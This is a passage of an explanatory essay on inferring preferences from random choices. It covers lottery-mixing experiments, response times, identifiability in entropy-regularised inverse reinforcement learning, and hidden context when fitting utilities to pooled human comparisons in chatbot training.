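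To test the link directly, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between two lotteries in each of 37 pairs. Each pair came up four times, with the repetitions scattered. For each pair, the students then chose one of five urns to mix the two lotteries, with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent chance of getting a given one. If a student's inconsistency was an attempt to mix, the proportions in the four earlier choices should match those of the urn.

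The students later chose a genuine mix in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total, but their earlier choices had the same proportions in only 15 per cent of those cases. Some mismatches would occur by chance, since four tosses of a fair coin give exactly two heads only 37.5 per cent of the time. But if the students had drawn independently from the mixes they later chose, about 40 per cent of cases would have matched. When students wanted 75 per cent of the lottery with the higher expected value, their earlier choices usually overshot that share. They had taken that lottery all four times in 71 per cent of these cases, compared with the 32 per cent that independent draws would produce.

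Students who were more inconsistent also chose to mix more often, with a correlation of 0.78. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute this to a common cause, because both inconsistency and mixing were more frequent when a student's estimated utilities for the two lotteries were close. In a second experiment, with 225 people online, they halved all the prizes in some questions to bring the options closer together. As predicted, the share of choices in which people took a free coin flip rose slightly, from 4.7 to 5.5 per cent.

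These results concern scattered repetitions, where people don't know how often a question will return and so can't easily plan a mix. For repetitions in a row, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues find Agranov and Ortoleva's evidence of a preference for mixing convincing, but say some subjects may have varied their answers because the announcement that questions would repeat seemed to invite it. They report that Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) confirmed the finding in a similar experiment, which compared three announced repetitions with a task where subjects chose a mix directly. The correlations between the two were 0.33 and 0.42 for two pairs of lotteries, so the tasks partly measured the same thing, but one could not replace the other.

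How common the preference for mixing looks depends on how the experimenter measures it. In a third experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 221 people could pay for coin flips. They did so only 4.5 per cent of the time, but 25 per cent of them paid at least once, compared with 29 per cent in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment. Offering only a coin may also understate the preference, because a coin gives only even odds. In the Zurich experiment, 64 per cent of the mixes that students chose had odds of 3 to 1.

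More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's design with new lotteries and 109 students in Rome. For hard questions, the rate of variation was 38 per cent when the repetitions were scattered and 27 per cent when they came in a row. For easy questions, the rates were 34 and 20 per cent. Manghi and colleagues treat the drop as noise and what remains as deliberate. But some of the drop may arise because each question came up four times in the scattered phase and only three times in a row, which left fewer chances to vary. They also found that variation depended less on differences in expected value than on the chances of winning nothing or the top prize, and suggest that people switch as their attention moves between these features. Shifting attention could make people switch without any wish to mix, so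 this explanation is somewhat at odds with calling the remainder deliberate.

In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the main explanations for why people choose mixtures. Stochastic choice accounted for most of the mixing, while a preference for mixing or an inability to compare the options accounted for only a small part. Together, the experiments suggest that an observer should treat scattered inconsistency mainly as noise from an agent who is nearly indifferent, and take deliberate mixing more seriously when the agent knows the same choice will come up again.

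### What response times add

People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, students averaged 14 seconds on a hard question when they first saw it and 5 seconds on an easy one. A slow choice therefore suggests a small gap in value, and response times can replace assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

Suppose that on each trial the agent perceives an advantage g of A over B, which equals the true difference in utility plus an error that averages zero. It takes A if g is positive and B if g is negative, and it decides faster the further g is from zero. The choices it makes within, say, two seconds are then the ones where the perceived gap was larger than some size x. So the share of all trials in which it has taken A by that deadline is P(g ≥ x), and the share in which it has taken B is P(g ≤ −x). The average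 of g is the true difference, which we can write as

$$u(A)-u(B)=\int_0^\infty\bigl[P(g\ge x)-P(g\le -x)\bigr]\,dx$$

If the agent has taken A at least as often as B by every deadline, the expression in brackets is never negative, so A is at least as good as B. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use this condition in *Time Will Tell*. The observer doesn't need to know the distribution of the errors, or exactly how the size of the gap affects the time. With a 60/40 split, the condition holds whenever the choices of B are no faster than the choices of A.

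It fails for the agent in the first section that took A in 60 per cent of trials although B was worth 1 more. That agent perceived A as better by 1 in 60 per cent of trials and B as better by 4 in the rest, so it would take B quickly and A slowly. If B takes one second and A takes three, after two seconds the agent has chosen B in 40 per cent of trials and A in none. After three seconds A leads by 60 per cent to 40. Because neither option leads throughout, the observer can't tell which is better, but doesn't wrongly conclude that A is. If the observer also knew that the two times corresponded to gaps of 4 and 1, they could calculate the true value of A minus B as 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.

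The method assumes that the variation is error. The hedging agent might spend two seconds on every choice. A would then be ahead of B from two seconds onwards, and the observer would conclude that the agent preferred A, even though it would rather have B for certain.

Response times have also been hard to interpret as evidence of deliberate mixing. When Agranov and Ortoleva's students answered a hard question three times in a row, the median time fell from 7 seconds to 2, about as long as it takes to move the mouse and click. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that the students weren't thinking the question through again. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that familiarity with the lotteries would also make people faster, even if they evaluated the lotteries afresh each time. The path of the mouse may be more informative, since Adamo and Coricelli found that a measure based on it predicted random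 choice better than response time did.

### What should an adviser conclude from a 60/40 split?

Suppose an adviser has to choose between A and B for someone who has chosen A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. The right choice depends on why the person's choices varied.

| Reason for the split | Which is better for the person? | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Neither | Choose either |
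| Indecision | The person has no ranking | Look for an option that clearly beats one of them |
| Experimentation | A, if other menus agree | Choose A |
| Error | A, if the errors are symmetric | Choose A |
| Changing taste | A on 60% of occasions | Find out the person's taste on the day |
| Preference for mixing | The split doesn't show | Offer the 60/40 mix |

Ok and Tserenjigmid work out the first three cases formally. If the person randomises only out of indifference, any split means that they consider the two options equally good.

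Indecision produces the same splits, but two options that a person can't compare needn't be equally good. Suppose someone judges options on two qualities and prefers one only if it is better on both. They can't rank (5, 0) against (0, 5). If we improve the first option to (6, 1), it beats (5, 0) on both qualities, but they still can't rank it against (0, 5). Someone who was indifferent between the original options would now always take the improved one. An adviser can try to tell indecision from indifference by making one option slightly better and seeing whether the split disappears. The test isn't conclusive, because someone who makes errors would also keep splitting their choices after a small improvement.

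Under Ok and Tserenjigmid's definition of experimentation, a person's most frequent choice from any menu is among the best in it, and the person never tries a worse option more often than a better one. A 60/40 split then favours A, but the adviser should check other menus first. In one of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples, a person chooses x over y two-thirds of the time, but when z is also available, they choose z 75 per cent of the time, y 25 per cent and x never. No strict ranking of x and y fits both menus, so the two must be equally good despite the uneven split.

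These rankings are valid only if the adviser has correctly identified the person's motive, which choices often don't reveal. Someone who follows Luce's rule chooses each option some of the time, so they pass the test for indifference, but they also pass the test for experimentation. If they are indifferent, A and B are equally good, but if they are experimenting, A is better.

If the person's tastes change, A suits them more often, but it may not be the better choice when the adviser can't find out their current taste. The person might care only a little about getting A on the days they prefer it and a great deal about getting B on the other days. Choice frequencies alone don't provide a common scale for comparing the strengths of the two preferences.

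The adviser can do the most harm to a person who prefers to mix. For the hedging agent, the 60/40 mix was worth 2.8, B alone 1 and A alone 0. An adviser who mistook the mix for error and chose A every time would give that agent the worst of the three options.

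## What can be recovered from random behaviour over many steps?

An adviser who chooses between A and B for someone else can treat each choice separately if today's choice leaves the same two options for tomorrow. But actions often change what an agent faces next. A driver may often turn left because she likes the road or because of where it leads, and an observer who knows only how often she turns left can't tell which.

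The usual model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent is in a *state* s and takes an action a. It gains a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with *transition probability* T(s′|s, a). A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. In reinforcement learning, a program looks for a policy that maximises the expected total of these discounted rewards. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from the policy.

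*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the costs can be recovered from a policy that minimises them. Very little can be recovered if the agent always takes a best action, because zero rewards everywhere would fit any behaviour, as zero payoffs would in a game. Adding an entropy term to the agent's objective rules out that explanation, because an agent with nothing to gain would then choose all its actions equally often.

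An observer who watches one long run can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities by counting, as long as the agent keeps returning to every state. Suppose the observer knows both exactly, as well as γ and the temperature τ.

### The soft Bellman equations

Suppose the agent maximises its expected discounted reward plus τ times the entropy of its action distribution at every step. Let V(s) be the most it can expect from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be what it can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards:

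$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

In each state, the agent faces the same problem as an agent that makes a single choice and values entropy, except that Q takes the place of utility. The solution is therefore the logit rule:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\tau}\right)\qquad\qquad V(s)=\tau\ln\sum_a\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

The equations for Q and V are the *soft Bellman equations*. In the ordinary Bellman equations, V is the highest Q, whereas here it is a smoothed maximum that approaches the highest Q as τ falls to zero. A program can solve the soft equations by starting from any guess for V and applying them repeatedly, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

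Taking the ratio of two action probabilities gives

$$\tau\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=r(s,a)-r(s,b)+\gamma\bigl(E[V(s')\mid s,a]-E[V(s')\mid s,b]\bigr)$$

The frequencies show how much better a is than b in total, but not how much of the difference comes from immediate reward and how much from better prospects.

### Maximum entropy over paths

Brian Ziebart and colleagues arrived at a closely related model in 2008 without assuming that the agent values entropy. Like Jaynes, they used entropy as the observer's rule for choosing a distribution. Their method, *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, selects the distribution over whole paths that has the highest entropy while matching certain averages in the data, such as the miles of motorway per trip. A path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

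If every action has only one possible result, this matches the soft Bellman policy for τ = 1 and a fixed number of undiscounted steps. Multiplying the action probabilities along a path cancels the V terms between successive steps, leaving only the rewards and a constant.

The path formula and the soft Bellman policy no longer agree when transitions are uncertain. One extension of the path formula, which Cao and colleagues discuss, multiplies the exponential by the probability of the chance events along the path. Suppose a driver chooses between a safe road worth 1 and a risky road worth 3 or −3 with equal probability. The risky road is worth 0 on average, so the soft Bellman policy takes the safe road 73 per cent of the time. The extended formula gives the safe road a weight of e¹ = 2.7 and the risky road a weight of 0.5e³ + 0.5e⁻³ = 10.1, so it predicts the risky road 79 per cent of the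 time. It also treats the outcome of the risky road as if the driver could choose it, implying that the good outcome occurs 99.8 per cent of the time instead of half the time.

An observer who relied on this formula could badly misjudge the rewards. If the driver takes the safe road 73 per cent of the time and the observer knows what the risky road can yield, the observer would infer a reward of 3.3 for the safe road, which is higher than the best outcome of the risky one.

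Ziebart's 2010 thesis solved the problem with *causal entropy*, which measures the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent has seen so far, and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Maximising it leads to the soft Bellman equations, in which the agent evaluates each action using the average of V over the states it might reach.

### Any value function fits

How much does the policy reveal about the rewards? Cao and colleagues prove that, for any policy in which every action has a positive probability, we can choose any function V of the states and find exactly one reward function that produces both that policy and that V:

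$$r(s,a)=\tau\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,E[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

It works because adding γE[V(s′)] to both sides gives Q(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + V(s). The probabilities sum to 1, so the smoothed maximum of these Q-values over actions is V(s). V therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equations, which have only one solution when γ is less than 1.

Take an animal that feeds at two sites, East and West. At each step it either stays where it is or moves to the other site. At East it stays 80 per cent of the time, and at West 50 per cent. Let τ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Two choices of V give these rewards at East:

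| Value function | Reward for staying at East | Reward for moving to West |
|---|---|---|
| V = 0 at both sites | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| V = 2 at East, 0 at West | −0.02 | 0.39 |

With V = 0, the rewards are the logarithms of the frequencies, and the animal gains more from staying. In the lower row, it gains more from moving. It stays most of the time anyway because moving leaves it at West, where its prospects are worse by 2, or 1.8 after discounting. So the more frequent action need not have the higher immediate reward, even for an agent that follows the logit rule perfectly.

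Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly treat V as constant, as if the agent cared only about its next reward. The data can never rule out this assumption because, by the theorem, the V = 0 reward exactly reproduces any policy with positive probabilities. As with choices from a single menu, a reward function for a single policy only restates how often the agent chooses each action.

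With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards but only n(k − 1) independent action frequencies, which leaves n unknowns, one value for each state. In a simulation with ten states and five actions, Cao and colleagues fitted rewards to a known policy from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were far from the true ones, even though the policy contained no sampling error.

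As in a single choice, an unknown default makes the ambiguity worse. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) shows that replacing one default policy π₀ with another, π₁, leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged if we also add τ ln(π₀/π₁) to the reward.

### What all the fitting rewards have in common

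Some comparisons do not depend on V. If two actions in the same state lead to each possible next state with the same probability, the V terms cancel, and the log ratio of the actions' frequencies gives the difference in their rewards. When transitions are deterministic, the policy also determines the difference in total discounted reward between any two routes with the same start state, end state and number of steps.

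The animal can get from East to West in two steps by staying and then moving, or by moving and then staying at West. The logarithms of the frequencies give (ln 0.8 + 0.9 ln 0.2) − (ln 0.2 + 0.9 ln 0.5) = 0.56 in favour of staying first. Both reward functions in the table give this figure, although only one of them makes moving pleasant.

Reward functions that fit the same policy also agree on some predictions. Any two of them differ by a term of the form γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ is some function of the states. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding such a *shaping* term never changes the optimal policy of an ordinary agent, and Adamczyk and colleagues extend the result to agents that value entropy. If an experimenter subtracts 1 from the animal's reward each time it leaves East, every reward function that fitted its earlier behaviour predicts that it will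 stay at East 90 per cent of the time instead of 80.

The predictions diverge if the discount factor changes. Suppose a less patient animal has the same rewards. How often would it stay at East?

| Discount factor | Rewards from V = 0 | Rewards from V = 2 at East, 0 at West |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 61% |
| 0 | 80% | 40% |

An animal with the first set of rewards behaves the same way however patient it is. An animal with the second set moves more when it is less patient, because it cares less about ending up at West.

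### How economists fix the rewards

Economists had met the same problem in studying decisions over time. In 1987 John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace bus engines. The state was the engine's mileage, and the actions were to keep the engine or replace it. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew about costs that didn't appear in the records and always took the best action given them, not that he valued entropy. If those hidden costs are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities obey the soft Bellman equations, apart from an added constant.

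Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that a researcher can work out the differences in Q from the choice probabilities, without solving the whole decision problem for each candidate reward function. Recovering the rewards from Q requires further assumptions. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that it is enough to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden costs and the reward for one action in every state.

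Fixing one action's reward works because it gives one equation for each state, which is enough to determine V. But the answer depends on which action the researcher fixes. If we set the reward for staying to zero at both sites, the animal loses 5.6 by moving from East to West and gains 4.2 by moving back. If we set the reward for moving to zero instead, it gains 0.95 by staying at East and 0.43 by staying at West. The animal therefore finds leaving West more rewarding than staying there under the first calculation, but less rewarding under the second. Setting an action's reward to zero everywhere assumes that the action is equally rewarding in every state, which may be reasonable for doing nothing but is doubtful for most other actions.

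### Watching the same rewards under different conditions

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to observe two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors or different transition probabilities. The reward formula has to hold for both, so for every state and action

$$\tau\ln\pi_1(a\mid s)+V_1(s)-\gamma_1E_1[V_1(s')]=\tau\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)+V_2(s)-\gamma_2E_2[V_2(s')]$$

These equations are linear in the unknown values, with nk equations for 2n unknowns. One constant always remains unknown, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that this constant is the only remaining unknown if the two settings differ enough. In their simulation, the original policy had a discount factor of 0.95. When they added a policy with a discount factor of 0.25, the fitted rewards matched the true ones up to a constant, apart from small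 numerical errors.

Two policies can also provide evidence against the model, which a single policy never could, if no reward function fits both. This can happen because the two policies usually give more equations than unknowns.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. When only the discount factors differ, this condition holds unless some quantity varies between states but no action can influence its expected value at the next step. There is no such quantity in the animal's case, because whether it stays or moves always determines where it will be.

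The weather is such a quantity for a farmer. We can't tell from farmers' work whether they enjoy rain, no matter how many farmers we watch or in how many climates. A bonus for every rainy day wouldn't change what they do, because they can't make it rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions.

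Changing the environment helps only because these results also assume that the reward depends on just the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state s′, adding a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the policy unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are. Observing two agents with the same discount factor would then never reveal Φ, however much their environments differ.

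In practice, the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make an uninformative pair of environments look informative. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues require the second smallest singular value of the estimated coefficient matrix (a measure of how far it is from losing rank) to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. Here k is the number of actions, and each estimated transition matrix is assumed to be within ε of the true one. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is about 3ε.

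### Predicting without knowing the rewards

An observer may not need the exact rewards to predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues give another rank condition, which shows when every reward function that fits the observed agents also gives the right policy there. They tested it in a grid of 100 squares where wind, blowing in one of four directions, pushes the agent. The agent can't influence the wind, so the rewards can't be identified. But once four agents had been observed under different wind patterns, observing more added no information, and the fitted rewards gave the right policy under a new pattern.

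A similar result appeared in a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. The model had 400 states, so identifying the rewards required a rank of 799, but two versions with different levels of volatility gave only 552. The fitted rewards still correctly predicted the firm's behaviour when volatility was 15 times the higher of those two levels.

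In the same model, the rewards can be recovered exactly by assuming that profit is a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, remaining capital and new investment. This leaves only the three weights to find, but the answer is right only if the firm cares about nothing else.

### When one agent is enough

A single policy can determine the rewards if the observer knows that they depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that, when transitions are deterministic, the policy determines these rewards up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

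The assumption can also be tested. If the animal cares only about which site it is at, and it stays at East 80 per cent of the time, then V must be higher at East by ln(4)/0.9 = 1.54. With that gap, it should also leave West 80 per cent of the time. The animal actually leaves West only half the time, so no reward that ignores its actions can explain its behaviour. If it did leave West 80 per cent of the time, we could conclude that East was worth 1.54 more per step than West.

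One agent can also be enough if it faces a deadline. On the last step there are no future rewards to consider, so an observer who knows what the final state is worth can infer the differences in immediate reward from how often the agent chooses each action. An animal with the lower row's rewards and nothing to gain after the deadline would stay at East only 40 per cent of the time on its last step. The observer can then use the animal's earlier choices to relate the rewards in different states. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues to show when these choices determine a reward function that stays the same over time.

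Recovering the rewards can fail if the agent has to pass through its states in a fixed rhythm. Suppose the steps alternate between day and night. If we add c to the daytime rewards and subtract c/γ from the night-time ones, the changes cancel over each cycle and the agent's behaviour stays the same.

### Why a greedy agent reveals less

These results depend on the agent responding smoothly to differences in value. A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the highest Q, so its policy shows which action is best but not by how much. An *epsilon-greedy* agent does the same, except that with a fixed probability ε it picks an action at random. As Rolland and colleagues point out, its action frequencies reveal no more about the size of the differences in Q than a greedy agent's choices do.

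If there are two actions and ε is 0.4, an epsilon-greedy agent takes the better one 80 per cent of the time, however large or small its advantage. At East, this matches our animal's behaviour exactly. Other states distinguish the epsilon-greedy agent from a logit agent, because the logit agent's split varies with how much better one action is than the other.

The identification results don't require the agent to follow the logit rule. Rolland and colleagues show that the same rank conditions apply if another strongly convex penalty, such as one based on squared probabilities, replaces the entropy term. The recovered rewards depend on the penalty, though, so the observer still needs to know which one the agent uses.

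### How much data does it take?

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) calculate how accurately rewards can be inferred from a finite record of states and actions, which is all a real observer has. No amount of data from one agent can single out the true reward function, so they aim to recover the reward function with the smallest average squared reward among those that fit the policy. The average is weighted by how often the agent takes each action in each state.

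Their method estimates the policy by maximum likelihood, then finds the fitting rewards that are closest to zero in this sense. Suppose the observer knows that the policy belongs to a family with D parameters, in which no action's probability falls below some minimum. After N steps, the average squared error in the rewards is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

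$$\frac{\tau^2 D\,m}{N}$$

where m is the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before the agent's position no longer depends on where it started. Four times as many steps therefore halve the typical error. An agent that lingers in one region for a long time takes longer to read, because successive observations tell the observer much the same thing.

If the observer knows only that Q varies smoothly with the state, the error shrinks more slowly. With d state variables and smoothness β (roughly, the number of times we can differentiate Q), the squared error falls in proportion to

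$$\left(\frac{\tau^2 k\,m}{N}\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

For β = 2, halving the typical error takes 8 times as much data with two state variables and 128 times as much with ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no method can improve this dependence on N by more than logarithmic factors, even if the observer knows which V to use.

These bounds assume that the observer can use the exact transition probabilities and the exact frequency with which the agent visits each state. Belomestny and colleagues also construct an estimator that uses only the observed run, but approximating the transitions and solving the equations step by step add further errors. In both cases the error is an average over the states the agent visits, so the estimates can be much worse for states it rarely visits.

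The guarantees also concern the estimate's distance from the chosen target, which may differ from the true rewards. For the animal, the target rewards at East are 0.34 for staying and −0.65 for moving. If its true rewards are −0.02 for staying and 0.39 for moving, more data will make the observer increasingly certain of the wrong ranking of the two actions.

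## What goes wrong when the source of the randomness is misjudged?

The observer of the animal at East and West knew how its action frequencies depended on its rewards, but observers of people usually have to guess why behaviour varies. If they guess wrong, more data will only make them more confident in the wrong preferences.

### Many steady people or one who varies?

Suppose that A makes up 60 per cent of a population's choices and B 40 per cent, but the records don't show who chose what. Everyone might choose A 60 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent of people might always choose A and the rest always B. An observer who applies the logit rule to the totals will conclude that A is worth 0.41τ more than B. In the second case, that is wrong for everyone, because each person has a firm preference and 40 per cent of them prefer B.

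Two choices from each person are enough to tell these populations apart. Steady choosers always repeat their choice, while people who mix independently repeat it with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If all ten people in a sample repeat their choice, the observer can be fairly sure they aren't all mixing 60/40, because ten such people would all repeat in only about one in 700 samples.

Most populations lie somewhere in between. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, and p averages 0.6 across people, the share who repeat their choice is

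$$0.52+2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

A repeat rate of 76 per cent therefore gives a variance of 0.12, which different mixes of people could produce. Half might be steady choosers while the other half mix 60/40, or half might take A 95 per cent of the time and the other half 25 per cent. A third choice from each person would help distinguish these cases, but only in a large sample.

The timing of the two choices also matters, because people whose tastes change from month to month will look steady if the observer asks them twice in one afternoon. People who mix deliberately may choose to switch, and so repeat themselves less than 52 per cent of the time.

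### Fitting one utility function to a divided population

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse this kind of pooling in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who made each choice. They focus mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, a program uses the logit rule to fit one utility function to all the comparisons, and further training steers the chatbot towards responses with high fitted utility.

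They prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often, the fitted utilities rank the options by *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. To see why, consider how the program adjusts the utility of option a. Raising it improves the fit as long as a wins more often in the data than the logit rule predicts. At the best fit, therefore,

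$$\sum_{b\ne a}\frac{1}{1+\exp(\hat u(b)-\hat u(a))}=\sum_{b\ne a}P(a\text{ beats }b)$$

where û is the fitted utility and τ = 1. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty that keeps the utilities finite, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Under the logit rule, an option with a higher utility always has a higher predicted average, so the options with higher utilities must also be the ones that win more often on average.

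Suppose 60 per cent of people rank the options A, B, C, the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes a mistake.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The fitted utilities rank B above A and predict that B will beat A in 58 per cent of comparisons, but B wins only 40 per cent. If the data had left out C, which is nobody's favourite, A would have ranked first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) stresses that Borda counts can do this, passing over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. The same paper cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas the set of possible chatbot responses is vast and the chatbot changes as the data come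 in. The fitted ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses people happened to compare.

B may still be reasonable for this population, since it is everyone's first or second choice. But it would be a mistake to read 1.55 and 1.24 as the preferences of a typical person who sometimes errs. An observer who compared the predictions with the data for each pair of options would notice the problem here, but with only two options the fit would be perfect.

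Pooling also gives people a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60 per cent who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40 per cent and A would win.

### When comparisons hide how much people care

In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of customers lose 1 from reading about it and 20 per cent gain 10. The average gain is 1.2, but four in five comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the fitted utility of including it is 1.39 lower than that of omitting it.

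No other way of analysing the comparisons would reliably fix this. If the low-income students gained only 1, the average would be −0.6, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same, reasonably behaved distribution for every option.

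When the noise differs between options, the errors can be large. In their simulation, each option is a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their own number to everyone. Options from 0.8 upwards are worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the other half, so every option is worth its own number on average. But option 0.9 wins only half of its comparisons, the same share as option 0.4, so the two get equal fitted utilities.

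Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to fit a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted share of comparisons that a wins against b is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between the means, called r², measures how much the visible options explain. They tested this on a collection of chatbot responses in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. Fitted separately, the two sets had r² values of 0.89 and 0.77. When the researchers pooled them without labels, r² fell to 0.53, which correctly suggested that something was missing from the data.

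The spread can also guide decisions. The researchers tested fitted utilities on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary utility function fitted to the pooled data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25 per cent of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its fitted distribution reduced this to 13 per cent, and was almost as accurate at recognising helpful answers (66 against 68 per cent).

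These spreads depend on the assumed form of the distributions. If the data contain only a 60/40 split between A and B, many combinations of means and spreads fit equally well, and none shows whether any individual chooses consistently. An observer who can should first record who made each comparison.

### When more risk-averse people look less so

Even an observer who follows one person can go wrong by putting the noise in the wrong place. Suppose a person's utility for an amount of money x is

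$$u(x)=\frac{1-\exp(-rx)}{r}$$

where a higher r means more aversion to risk. The person chooses between 4 for certain and a gamble that pays 10 or 1 with equal probability. Without noise, they would take the gamble if r were below 0.16 and the safe option if it were above.

If we add logit noise with τ = 1, a person with r = 0.21 takes the safe option 54 per cent of the time, because it is worth 0.17 more to them than the gamble. At r = 1, the difference is also 0.17, so the frequency is the same. An observer who knows τ and sees 54 per cent still can't tell a mildly risk-averse person from a strongly risk-averse one.

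This happens because all the utilities lie between 0 and 1/r. As r rises, the differences between them shrink while the noise stays the same size, so the person's choices become almost random. At r = 1, the logit rule predicts that they would choose a certain 10 over a certain 4 only 50.5 per cent of the time.

*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that the standard use of random utility models for risk and time preferences can go wrong in this way. The working-paper version (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) proves that the problem arises for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier than the other, with either of the two most common families of utility functions and any independent, identically distributed noise added to utility. Beyond some level of risk aversion, the model predicts that further increases in risk aversion make a person more likely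 to choose the riskier gamble. Larger prizes make this worse, because they bring the turning point closer to the level of risk aversion at which the person is indifferent between the two gambles.

To remedy this, Apesteguia and Ballester put the noise in the parameter. On each occasion, the person draws a slightly different r and takes whichever option is better at that r. The table compares the two models for the choice above. In the right-hand column, the noise in r follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 0.2.

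| Typical r | Safe option, noise added to utility | Safe option, noise added to r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 31% |
| 0.21 | 54% | 56% |
| 0.41 | 59% | 78% |
| 1 | 54% | 99% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |

With noise in r, the frequency of safe choices always rises with risk aversion, so an observer who knows the size of the noise can infer r from that frequency. With noise in utility and τ = 1, the frequency never exceeds 59 per cent, whatever the value of r. An observer who assumed this kind of noise and saw someone take the safe option 80 per cent of the time would have to conclude that τ was below 1.

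Apesteguia and Ballester re-estimated the risk aversion of 253 subjects from an earlier experiment, using a different family of utility functions. They obtained 0.66 with noise in utility and 0.75 with noise in the risk-aversion parameter. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The subjects' true risk aversion is unknown, so we can't tell from this comparison which estimates are right, but the gap has the direction and pattern the theory predicts. Estimates of the subjects' impatience barely differed between the models (0.27 and 0.26), because the problem becomes serious for impatience only when some payments are very far in the future.

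Quantal response equilibrium also adds noise to expected utility, so it has the same difficulty when researchers allow for risk aversion. Apesteguia and Ballester (2024) helped develop a model for people who differ in both risk and time preferences.

Noise in the parameter can't explain all of the randomness either. Every value of r favours 10 over 4, so a person whose only noise was in r would never take 4 when 10 was available, and a single such choice would refute the model. A realistic model probably needs both kinds of noise.

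### Which wrong models still give the right preferences?

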